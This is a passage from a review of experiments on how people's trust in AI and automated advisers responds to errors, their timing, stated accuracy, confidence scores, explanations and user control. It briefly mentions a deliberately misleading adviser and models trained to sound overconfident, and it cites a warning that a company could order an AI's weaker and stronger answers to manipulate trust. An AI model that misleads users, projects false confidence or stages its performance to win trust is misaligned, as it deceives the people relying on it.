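In the fourth experiment, some participants received advice from another participant and others from OpenAI's GPT-5. Across all five conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with them from the start, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time with the AI and 65% with a human. A perfect record helped the AI much more than it helped the human.

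The researchers called both the human and the AI adviser "an advisor", so these figures do not show the preference for advice labelled as AI that Logg and colleagues found. Most people who talked to the AI guessed what it was. About half of those who talked to a human thought they were talking to an AI, but they were no more likely to be persuaded. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans' and used far more mathematics. When arguing for a true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. The AI's advantage may therefore have come mostly from better arguments. Human advisers who could not explain a correct answer may also have got less credit for it.

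#### Mistaken or deceptive

After the first experiment, participants rated on seven-point scales how likely it was that the adviser's wrong statements were honest errors and how likely that someone had instructed it to mislead them. They gave the unhelpful adviser 5.7 for error and 5.9 for deception. The mixed adviser scored 4.9 on both, and the helpful one 4.3 and 4.2. Participants had noticed that the unhelpful adviser was often wrong, but they could not tell whether it was making honest errors or had been instructed to mislead them.

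Its four wrong answers out of four were a clue, since an adviser guessing between two answers would have only a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four wrong. But the clue was weak, because many of the questions were designed to mislead, and an honest adviser might have been misled too. A user can learn from an adviser that is reliably wrong about questions with two answers by choosing the other answer, but she learns nothing from one that is merely ignorant.

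### How much one error costs

Two experiments followed people from one answer to the next and roughly measured the effect of a single error. In the first, *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017), 21 people inspected drinking glasses in a simulated factory. A warning light indicated whether each glass was faulty, and participants decided whether to pass the glass or examine it. They then saw its true condition and rated their trust in the light. Each person inspected 30 glasses with each of four lights, which were correct 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

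One failure lowered trust by 0.17 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two failures in a row lowered it by 0.32 and three by 0.58. Four successes in a row raised it by 0.20, and a fifth added almost nothing. Some of this asymmetry may be ordinary learning rather than bias. A failure also lowered trust less when it came later in a session.

The third failure in a row reduced trust more than the first, whereas under the Beta-Binomial rule it should reduce trust less. Participants may have suspected that the light had broken, since a light that is right 80% of the time has a less than 1% chance of failing on three given trials in a row. These runs were rare, perhaps one per participant over the whole experiment, so the figure of 0.58 is imprecise.

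In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied errors that an AI makes with high confidence. Participants saw 60 questions about made-up facts, each with a simulated AI's answer and a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned whether they had won.

The AI was normally right 70% of the time. A confidence score above 55% always meant a right answer, and a score below 45% always meant a wrong one. A comparison group saw only answers that fit this pattern. About 18 of the 60 answers were wrong, but the group's bets rose as they learned to read the scores. Frequent errors therefore did not stop people from making good use of the AI, as long as people could identify them from the scores.

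Other participants saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with confidence scores between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal answers. They bet an average of 5 cents and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the comparison group. The scores were informative again for the last 45 answers, but people were slow to use them fully. Right answers with very low scores did less damage than confident errors.

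Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. One error lowered bets by 0.5 cents, which could be due to chance. Three errors lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4, while seven and nine lowered them no more than five did. The bets measure how well participants thought they could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI, because someone who was sure that an answer was wrong could also bet the full 10 cents.

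### When an error ends acceptance

On this evidence, one visible error usually lowers acceptance a little and rarely ends it. The same loss of trust can have very different consequences depending on whether the user has a good alternative, such as the commuter's printed timetable.

Yu's participants could not inspect the glasses themselves, so they would probably have done best by always following the light, even when it was only 70% accurate, but they sometimes overruled it. Dietvorst's participants could use their own forecasts instead of the model's, and many did. They also had to choose one or the other for the whole task, so a modest loss of confidence could lead them to abandon the model entirely. If they could have accepted or rejected each forecast separately, the same loss of confidence might only have reduced the model's influence.

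Confidence in her own answer can make a user less likely to accept an agent's advice, even if her opinion of the agent stays the same. In Dietvorst and colleagues' second study, some participants earned a bonus for coming within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the usual 5. They were about as confident in the model as the other participants but more confident in themselves, and they chose the model less often. Jones and colleagues found the same tendency when they combined their experiments. Among people whose original answer was right, an estimated 82% of those who were 50% sure switched to the wrong answer on the AI's advice, compared with 60% of those who were 90% sure.

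People's confidence in their own answers can also partly replace feedback, but only for the question at hand. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, the first four conversations were about questions that participants felt sure of. Even without feedback, those who disagreed with an adviser accepted 83% of the helpful adviser's answers and 53% of the unhelpful one's. Afterwards, they rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one. Yet on the final question, where they were unsure, 89% of them took the unhelpful adviser's advice.

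## Experiments on whether early errors do more harm than late ones

A visible error usually makes people slightly less willing to accept an agent's advice, but the size of the effect may depend on when the error comes. It is hard to tell from ordinary use whether timing matters, because an agent that fails on its first few questions is often a bad agent that will keep failing. Researchers therefore show different groups the same outputs, with the same overall accuracy, but put the errors first for one group and last for another.

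Some experiments add a group that sees the errors spread evenly, which lets researchers tell whether a gap between the early-error and late-error groups comes from unusually harmful early errors or unusually harmless late ones. In one, described in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), 359 people worked with an image model that was right 60% of the time. Its errors came mostly near the start, mostly near the end or spread throughout.

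An unbiased learner loses more trust after an early error than after a late one, and her average trust along the way is lower. But if she sees every answer, she ends at the same level of trust in either order. The order itself has therefore been shown to affect people's judgement only if the early-error and late-error groups still differ after both have seen every answer.

Even a difference at the end may be reasonable. Putting all the errors early or late makes the agent seem to improve or break down, and someone who thinks it has changed should give more weight to its latest answers.

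### Insect experts and a poor classifier

The best-known evidence that early errors do more harm comes from Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*. They recruited 116 people to review a simulated system that named insects and similar animals in photographs. It labelled 40 images, 19 correctly and 21 wrongly, and highlighted the parts of each image that supposedly supported the label. Some participants saw all the correct labels first and others saw all the wrong ones first. The researchers did not tell participants which labels were right.

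About half the participants had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology. The rest were mostly computing students who knew little about insects. After every five images, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

Order had a clear effect only among the experienced participants. Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lost it as they saw more errors. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust, which rose only slightly even though the last 19 labels were all correct. Their average rating was the lowest of any group.

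Much of this pattern can arise without bias. The table shows the eight ratings someone would give if they started with the commuter's belief of 0.80, recognised every error and followed the Beta-Binomial rule.

| Images seen | Belief, correct labels first | Belief, wrong labels first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
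| Average of all eight ratings | 0.78 | 0.33 |

This unbiased learner also has much lower average trust if she sees the errors first. Between her first and last ratings, her belief rises by 11 points if the errors come first and falls by 39 points if they come last. Nourani and colleagues interpret a similar pattern as a sign that a bad start stops experts from adjusting their trust, but ordinary learning could have produced it.

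The final questions provide better evidence. After the last image, participants estimated how often the system had been right. Everyone had seen the same 19 correct labels, but experienced participants who saw them first gave significantly higher estimates than those who saw the errors first. This order effect runs against what a sensible observer might conclude. A system that makes all its errors first has almost certainly improved, because that order is only one of about 131 billion possible arrangements of 19 correct and 21 wrong labels. However, scores on a longer trust questionnaire, also completed at the end, did not differ significantly between the two orders.

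Participants' comments suggest that some experts had stopped judging the system fairly. Of the 27 who saw the errors first, 11 said they did not trust the system at all, 5 said their trust had fallen, and only 8 said it had risen, although the system became perfect halfway through. One participant noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier mistakes "were too scandalous". Of the 28 who saw the errors last, 21 correctly described a decline.

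The novices overestimated the system's accuracy whichever order they saw. Nourani and colleagues think the novices missed many of the errors, and that novices who could recognise errors might react as the experts did. The highlighting may have made errors harder to spot. A human entomologist had marked the features she would use to identify each animal, so a wrong label came with a plausible explanation.

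### Early failures during use

*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments on whether people keep relying on a predictive algorithm after it makes a substantial error. An error soon after people started using the algorithm caused a large, lasting drop in reliance, while an error after long use caused a smaller drop that soon passed.

The commuter's arithmetic predicts the larger initial fall. The persistence of that fall is more informative, because a run of good predictions should undo most of the damage. It suggests that people held the early error against the algorithm, unless those who relied on it less also paid less attention to its later predictions.

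In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), participants guided a real robot through a slalom course while doing a second task. They could let the robot steer itself or share control with it. The robot's reliability dropped at different points in different runs, and a recorded message announced each wrong turn and its penalty. The drops affected how much participants trusted the robot and how often they switched between these two modes.

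Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* to see how quickly people took back control. When reliability dropped early in a run, participants heard more warnings before they changed modes and were slower to react to the latest one. An early failure therefore seems to have made them slower to abandon the robot's automatic steering.

This is weak evidence, because only 39 of the 400 mode changes followed a warning. But a new operator might well react slowly, because she has not yet seen the robot working normally and may not know whether a wrong turn is the robot's fault or hers. Desai and colleagues found that participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. The task was also so demanding that participants needed the robot's help, which made that help hard to give up.

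In a later experiment, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) measured trust while the robot was moving. They found that early drops in reliability lowered trust, but that ratings taken after the run did not show the loss. According to a later summary of the work, trust fell steeply after a drop in reliability and recovered slowly while the robot performed well. Operators who saw an early failure had time to regain trust by the end of the run, so a researcher who asked only then could conclude that early failures did no harm.

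### One severe error at the end

Evidence that late errors do more harm comes mostly from ratings that people give after the task ends. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to check an AI's labels on 14 images. Some played a military operator looking for threats, and others played a social media moderator protecting teenagers from harmful content. The AI made at most one mistake, always a false alarm, on the first image, the last or one in between.

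Another group had already judged which false alarms were severe. Participants learned the correct label after each image and answered a 12-item trust questionnaire once, after the last image. The table gives their average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Type of error | Error first | Error at a random point | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

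A minor error had almost no effect on trust wherever it occurred. A severe error lowered trust, which was lowest when the error was the last thing participants saw. Averaged over both kinds of error, trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last.

That gap of 0.10 is small. The two groups that saw no errors differed by 0.14, and error severity could not have caused that difference. The gap for severe errors is larger, at 0.26, but with about 45 people in each group, its margin of error is also roughly 0.26. Freel and colleagues found significant differences between individual groups only in the military scenario, where a severe final error produced lower trust than no error or a minor one. They list no significant difference between a severe error at the start and the same error at the end, the comparison that isolates the effect of order.

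Their overall analysis gives somewhat more support to an effect of timing. The effect remained significant, though only just (p = 0.047), when they excluded people who had seen no errors. Excluding those people weakened the evidence that timing mattered more for severe errors (p = 0.08).

One moderator who saw the AI fail on its first image said that it went from a bad tool to a "surprisingly really good" one. Some military operators were less forgiving and said that one serious mistake was enough to show that people should always check the AI's work. Drawing on *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), Freel and colleagues suggest that people may forgive an early mistake if the AI then performs reliably. But they also note that Rossi and colleagues found that severe errors by robots harmed trust more at the start of an interaction than at the end.

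A smaller experiment shows more clearly how a bad ending affects what people remember. In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a flat-pack table. The robot succeeded twice, partly succeeded twice and failed twice. One group saw the robot improve, another saw it decline, and a third saw the failures in the middle.

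After each video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how competently the robot had done that task. After the last video, they played a short memory game and then rated the robot's overall competence.

| Order of videos | Average rating after each video | Overall rating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Improving | 3.46 | 3.44 |
| Failures in the middle | 3.73 | 3.56 |
| Declining | 3.61 | 2.18 |

The groups judged the individual performances similarly, but the group that saw the failures last remembered the robot as much less competent. That group also trusted the robot less (2.59, compared with 3.68 for the group that saw it improve). Luebbers and colleagues call this a recency bias and recommend averaging ratings taken throughout an experiment.

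Their explanation, that people give extra weight to whatever came last, is incomplete. Late failures did lower the final rating, but participants who saw the robot improve did not rate it above their own average, as the explanation would predict. The remedy is also less certain than it looks, because the question after each video was only about that video. The answers show that participants recognised good and bad performance, but not what they thought of the robot as a whole at that point.

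The timing of an error may also affect people's ratings of an AI differently from their behaviour. In a student experiment that the Berlin University Alliance describes, people rated an AI as more trustworthy when its error came early than when it came late. But the timing did not significantly affect how far they moved their own estimates towards its advice. The students suggest that many participants may not have noticed the errors.

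### A second chance in later sessions

People usually return to an agent after a break, so their trust in it can fall or recover over time. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, followed 201 people through three sessions, two days apart. In each session, participants looked for two homes in the Dutch city of Delft that met a list of requirements, such as a maximum rent. For each search, only one of the 12 homes on the website met every requirement. Participants could search by hand or ask an AI system for a suggestion, and earned £0.25 for each correct choice.

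The system's advice was either all good or all bad within a session. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the eight possible sequences of good and bad sessions, and measured trust at the end of each session.

When participants had one bad session followed by two good ones, their trust recovered, rising significantly after the second session and again after the third. Trust fell significantly whenever a bad session followed a good one.

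Tolmeijer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that first impressions matter. Participants whose only good session came first had higher average trust across the three sessions than those whose only good session came last. The first group's average was also no lower than that of participants who had a bad session followed by two good ones. The researchers take this as a sign that missing the first opportunity to build trust does lasting damage.

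Those averages have the same problem as Nourani and colleagues'. The table shows the beliefs of an unbiased learner who starts at 0.80 and sees two pieces of advice per session.

| Sequence of sessions | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, bad | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Bad, bad, good | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Bad, good, good | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

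The unbiased learner too has a higher average when the only good session comes first, and that average slightly exceeds the one for a bad session followed by two good ones. Both results can therefore occur without first impressions having any special influence. Among people who had two good sessions and one bad one, average trust did not differ significantly between the three possible orders, although the unbiased learner's average would be 17 points higher if the bad session came last than if it came first. This suggests that a late bad session may do somewhat more harm than ordinary learning predicts.

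The third session offers a cleaner comparison. Some participants had seen a bad session and then a good one, others had seen them in the reverse order, and both groups now received good advice. Those who had the bad session first asked for the system's suggestion in 67% of searches, compared with 58% for those who had the good session first. But they accepted the suggestions they saw less often, 63% of the time compared with 82%. Over all searches, the two groups therefore followed the advice at similar rates, 42% and 48% respectively. With about 25 people in each group, none of these gaps is large enough to rule out chance.

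### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measure trust at different times. Freel's and Luebbers's evidence that late errors do more harm comes from ratings taken at the end, when people who saw an early error have had time to regain trust and those who saw a late error have not. *When Algorithms Err* tracked people's reliance during use and found that early errors did more harm. Desai and colleagues saw both patterns in one experiment, where an early loss of trust showed up in measurements during the run but not in those taken afterward.

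Better timing cannot remove this problem entirely, because an experiment cannot equalise both total accuracy and the number of successes since the error. In Freel and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw the error first saw 13 correct labels after it. To give the late-error group the same chance to recover, the researchers would have to show that group 13 more correct labels, but the group would then have seen a more accurate AI.

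The experts in Nourani and colleagues' study do not fit this explanation, because their final estimates of accuracy still favoured the system that began well. Unlike Freel's participants, they had to judge each label for themselves. After 21 errors, an expert who was unsure about a butterfly could easily take a correct label for another error, as the theory of confirmatory bias predicts. Freel's participants could not do this, because they learned the right answer after every image. The harm from early errors may therefore fade when people get feedback but last when they are unsure of the right answer. Testing this would require an experiment that varies both feedback and the order of errors.

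The number of errors also differed greatly. A single failure followed by 13 successes looks like an accident, but 21 failures in a row suggest that the system is useless. Some of Nourani's experts had probably made up their minds long before they saw the first correct label.

The severity of an error has a clearer effect on how much harm it does than on whether it does more harm early or late. In Freel and colleagues' experiment, order made a noticeable difference only for severe errors, which did more harm when they came late. Rossi and colleagues found instead that severe errors did more harm when they came early. Severe errors probably make any order effect easier to see, while other features of the experiment determine its direction.

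An error doesn't affect how a user judges an agent until the user notices it, so when they notice it matters more than when it happened. This is especially important for conversational agents, because users often get no feedback on whether the answers are right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on people who never learned that they were wrong. A traveller might ask an agent about taking a bicycle on a train, then about luggage and lunch, and learn only on the platform that the first answer was wrong, after she has already received the later ones.

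That experiment varied how many errors a chatbot made, not their order. Most of the evidence on order comes from studies of image labels, robots and numerical predictions, in which each output is separate from the others. A chatbot can defend an early mistake or admit it later in the same conversation, so its errors may have a different effect.

### Users who are free to leave

Most of these experiments could not have detected the harm that early errors are most likely to do, which is to make people stop using the system. Nourani's participants had to review all 40 images, so an expert who would have closed the program after five wrong labels had to stay for the 19 correct ones. The participants of Freel and Luebbers also had to watch to the end.

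Luebbers and colleagues suggest that a robot could avoid scheduling risky tasks near the end of an interaction, or prolong the interaction after a failure. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could use the same principle to manipulate people by giving its weaker answers first and its best last. Both ideas assume that the user stays until the end, since a strong finish can't raise the trust of someone who left after the first weak answer.

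The effect of an error's timing may also depend on whether people must either use an agent or ignore it. *When Algorithms Err* found that timing no longer had a significant effect when people had more control over how they used the predictions. One possible reason is that people who face an all-or-nothing choice drop the algorithm when their trust falls below a certain level, and an early error is more likely to push it that low.

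Participants in Tolmeijer and colleagues' study were free to ignore the system, so their choices give a rough idea of how many people one bad session drives away. Before anyone had seen any advice, 66% of those about to have a bad first session asked for a suggestion, compared with 71% of those about to have a good one. On the first search of the second session, the figures were 59% and 73%. The gap between the groups thus grew by about 9 points after the first session, a change that could be due to chance. Only continued failure had a large effect. Among people who received bad advice in all three sessions, the share who asked for a suggestion fell from 54% on the first search to 29% on the last.

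Participants had less reason to abandon the agent than people often do in everyday use. Searching by hand was deliberately tedious, opening a suggestion took one click, and participants could check the suggested home against the requirements before accepting it. They also received £1 more for each later session they completed. Of the 255 people in the first session, 17% did not return for the second. The study ended with 100 people in the groups that started with bad advice and 101 in those that started with good advice. If the groups began at equal size, bad advice did not make people more likely to quit the study.

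To measure early abandonment, researchers would have to let participants switch to a good alternative without losing pay, stop showing them the agent's answers once they switched, and count how many came back. The analysis would also have to include the people who switched. Tolmeijer and colleagues left 26 people who never used the system out of their trust results, which was reasonable because those people had nothing to rate. But if an early error drives away the least tolerant users, average trust among those who remain may look high because the others have gone.

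## Experiments on setting expectations and keeping trust matched to performance

An early error is most likely to drive a user away when she knows little else about the agent, so a company can try to tell her more beforehand. Suppose the commuter again starts with 4 imagined successes and 1 imagined failure, and returns to her printed timetable if her belief in the agent falls below 0.70. This time the railway company first tells her that the agent answered 80 of 100 test questions correctly. If she counts each test question as much as one of her own, she now has 84 successes and 21 failures. Her belief is still 0.80, but a failure on her first question lowers it only to 0.79, so she keeps using the agent. Even if she counts ten test questions as one of her own, the failure lowers her belief only to 0.75.

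The figure helps her only if it is accurate for the questions she asks. If the agent gets half of them wrong, the same announcement keeps her using it longer than she should. A good intervention therefore helps people accept more right advice and reject more wrong advice, rather than only raising their trust.

### Stated accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how much weight people give to a model's stated accuracy. In their first experiment, 1,994 participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their own. The researchers told some participants that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large data set, and gave others no figure. All groups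 saw the same model predictions. Halfway through the 40 predictions, participants learned their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

People who had read a high accuracy figure switched to the model's answer more often. The figure came from a test on a large data set, but it explained only 1.4% of the variation in switching after participants got feedback on 20 predictions, down from 6.1% before. The researchers had tested the models on 500 people. Someone who knew this and weighted all the evidence equally would still expect about 90% accuracy from a model that had scored 90% in the test, even after seeing it get 16 out of 20 right. Participants may have had good reason to trust their own experience more, because a model can do worse in use than in testing. But Yin and colleagues warn that people may wrongly distrust an accurate model if its first few predictions are poor.

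The model's stated accuracy mattered least when the model did badly. In a second experiment, with 757 people, stated accuracies of 60% and 90% still led to different behaviour after participants learned that the model had scored 100%, but no longer did after they learned that it had scored 55%. In a third experiment, a wider gap, between 50% and 90%, made a difference even after a score of 55%.

People can't use a model's overall accuracy to decide which of its predictions to reject. In the first experiment, that figure made people more or less likely to follow a model that was equally good in every group. Participants' own scores may have been more useful to them. After the feedback, all ten groups agreed with the model more often, including those who had expected it to be right 95% of the time and learned that it had scored 80%. Only 3.4% of participants had done at least as well as the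 model, and people seem to have compared its score with their own. Yin and colleagues therefore propose asking people to try a task themselves before they use a model. A commuter who thinks she reads timetables correctly 70% of the time might find that her real score is 55%. She would then have less reason to stop using the agent after one error.

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies helped people understand a system's stated accuracy, but that this understanding did not necessarily lead them to rely on the system more appropriately.

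### Preparing people for mistakes

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested three ways to prepare people for an email assistant that highlights meeting requests and offers to add them to a calendar. People in a preliminary test expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers made it right only 50% of the time. The first preparation was a dial showing the 50% figure. The second was a table of example sentences with the assistant's verdict on each, including an apparent mistake. The third was a slider for choosing between fewer missed requests and fewer false alarms. All three draw on the theory that people are dissatisfied when a product does worse than they expected.

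In a study with 116 people, those who saw the dial expected the assistant to be right about 68% of the time, compared with 79% for those who did not. The dial brought expectations closer to the assistant's actual accuracy, but they were still well above the 50% people had just read.

In a second study, 325 people used the assistant to deal with 20 emails. One version missed eight meeting requests and raised two false alarms, while the other missed two and raised eight. Both were right half the time, yet participants thought the version with more false alarms was right about 71% of the time and the other 58%. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that people can easily ignore a needless highlight, whereas a missed request makes them read more carefully and enter the meeting by hand. Errors may therefore damage people's opinion of an agent more when they create more work.

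Preparation made participants more accepting of the assistant only with the version that missed more requests. Acceptance was the average of their answers to five questions, such as whether they would use the assistant or recommend it. With this version, the score was 5.23 out of 7 for people who had received one kind of preparation and 4.56 for those who had received none. With the other version, the prepared group scored slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance. Preparation did not make people faster or more accurate at handling their email.

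The slider had the clearest effect, although only 18 people used it alone with the version that missed more requests. Their opinion of the assistant fell by 0.17 points after use, compared with 0.81 for people given no preparation. The researchers had fixed each version's mistakes in advance, so moving the slider apparently didn't change them, and feeling in control may have been enough to produce the effect.

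### A small amount of real control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues gave people a little control over a forecasting model. They asked 288 people to forecast how 20 students had done on a mathematics test, and told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it.

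A second study, with 816 people, tested how small the adjustment could be.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share choosing the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

Cutting the limit on how far people could change the model's forecasts from 10 percentiles to 2 had no detectable effect on how many people chose the model. The 2-percentile limit also restricts how much error those changes can add. If someone changes forecasts by an average of 1.33 percentiles, the average error can't grow by more than 1.33 percentiles, even if every change is in the wrong direction.

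A further study tested how adjusting a model's forecasts affects accuracy. After a first round using an assigned method, 818 people chose a method for ten more forecasts. Those who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as the 18.2 for those who used it unaltered. Those who chose to adjust it freely missed by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves missed by 24.5. More careful people may have chosen different methods, so these differences may not be due only to the method. But the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and the groups offered limited adjustment made smaller errors.

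Limiting how many of a model's forecasts people could change worked less well than limiting the size of the changes. In a study from an earlier version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. More people chose to use the model when they could overrule ten of its 20 forecasts. However, some of their changes were large, and their results were no better than those of people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all.

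Control also made people more tolerant of errors. After the first round of the study with 818 people, participants learned how far off their forecasts had been. Those who had used the model unaltered became less satisfied with the method and less confident in it, while those who could adjust the forecasts did not. For the second round, 30% of the people who could adjust forecasts in the first round chose to use the model unaltered, compared with 12% of those who couldn't. This fits the finding in *When Algorithms Err* that the timing of an error no longer clearly mattered when people had more control.

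In these studies the model forecast better than most participants, so using it more was an improvement. But being able to adjust its forecasts did not help participants tell the good ones from the bad. Limiting adjustments to 2 percentiles attracted about as many people as limiting them to 10, so they seem to have valued having a say more than correcting mistakes. Allowing adjustments might therefore make a poor model popular too. It is also hard to apply this approach to a chatbot, because people can't make a small percentage adjustment to advice like "take the 9.14".

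### Explanations

Explanations are meant to let users check how an agent reached its answer. *User Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf, 2016) followed 15 people as they worked with a program that sorts interview passages into categories. For some participants, the program listed the words and punctuation it based each choice on. Participants thought aloud for an hour or more and rated their trust at intervals.

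Holliday and colleagues describe two people from each group in detail. Trust rose until the middle of the session and then fell back to where it had started for those who saw explanations, while it started low and fell for those who did not. The people who saw explanations talked mostly about how well the program was doing. The others complained that they could not tell how it worked, and one said he knew it would not be perfect, "but I don't know how it's doing it".

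Those comments suggest that explanations lead people to judge an agent by its performance instead of worrying about its method. This is tentative because the study had so few participants, and overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Holliday and colleagues also did not compare trust with the program's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the higher ratings were deserved.

According to the summary in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, larger experiments found that explanations can make people rely on an AI more without improving the decisions they make with it. Access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but a citation can raise trust even when the source barely supports the answer. A user who doesn't check an explanation learns only that the agent can produce one. The explanations that Dzindolet and colleagues gave their students could also raise trust too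 far.

### Stating confidence in each answer

Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a confidence statement can help the user decide when to follow the agent. Suppose the agent is right 95% of the time on half of the commuter's questions and 45% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 70%, the same as hers, so she gains nothing by asking it if she can't tell the two kinds of question apart. If it reliably says when it is unsure, she can follow it on the first half and use the printed timetable for the rest. She will then be right 82.5% of the time, even though the agent's accuracy hasn't changed.

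The gain disappears if the agent sounds sure of everything. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites findings that English-language models are less accurate when they express certainty. Training may encourage models to sound certain. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the people whose ratings developers use to train models often prefer confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

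People can misread a chatbot's confidence figure even when it is accurate. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about designs that displayed the chatbot's confidence. Some thought 85% meant an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

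Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who judged a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw the chatbot's confidence as a label, as a percentage or in words, others saw information about its sources, and a comparison group saw neither. This information had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever version they saw.

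That result resembles Yin and colleagues' finding that observed performance outweighs a stated figure. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) compared the effects of a model's confidence and its accuracy more directly. The model's confidence in its individual predictions affected how accurate people thought it was, but its stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether they followed its predictions.

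One interviewee told Warren and colleagues how he would react to a confident answer that turned out to be wrong: "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." People often misjudge how they will behave, but participants in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment did bet less after confident errors. They also learned to use reliable scores with practice, so the small effects that Warren and colleagues measured after a single answer might be larger with repeated use.

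Making people more cautious about an AI's answers can also lead them to reject correct ones. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output made people less likely to follow wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. A designer who looked only at over-reliance would miss the second effect.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* also encourages developers to tell users when a model changes. This could help a traveller in Gans's abstention trap, who would otherwise not notice that the model had improved.

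### Adjusting the help to the user's trust

Agents usually show every user the same confidence statements and explanations, even though one user may trust the agent too much and another too little. Srinivasan and Thomason tested an AI that changes its help as the user's trust rises and falls. Besides the doctors, they studied laypeople answering school science questions. Each participant worked through 30 problems and rated their trust in the AI out of 10 after each one.

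If the last rating was below 5, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its next answer. If it was above 8, the AI added a reason or two why that answer might be wrong. For example, it might recommend bronchitis as the diagnosis but mention a symptom that suggested a different illness. A language model wrote both kinds of text in advance.

When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13–31%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. When trust was high, the counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23%. The sum of the two error rates fell in both cases, so the drop in one error was not cancelled out by a rise in the other. The share of correct final answers rose by 10–19% when trust was low and 8–20% when it was high.

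Showing the same text every time worked less well. Always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate overall, and on one version of the science task it increased under-reliance among people with low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these users had seen too many persuasive explanations of wrong answers and stopped believing the explanations at all.

These comparisons are limited because they cover only the moments when trust was very low or very high, and the extra text may have affected which people reached those moments. A later experiment is more convincing because it also counted every disagreement, whatever the level of trust. In that experiment, people who received both kinds of text, each at the appropriate time, made the fewest reliance errors and gave the most correct answers.

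A compulsory ten-second wait after the AI's answer also helped when trust was high, by reducing over-reliance, but a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking did little when trust was low. Users also had to wait 15 seconds after a supporting explanation appeared, so some of the explanation's benefit may have come from the extra time.

The last experiment replaced the simulated AI with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, and compared two groups of 30 people on the science questions.

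| Trust before the question | What the researchers measured | Same help throughout | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Right advice rejected | 65% | 44% |
| Above 8 | Wrong advice accepted | 56% | 42% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Final answers correct | 58% | 68% |

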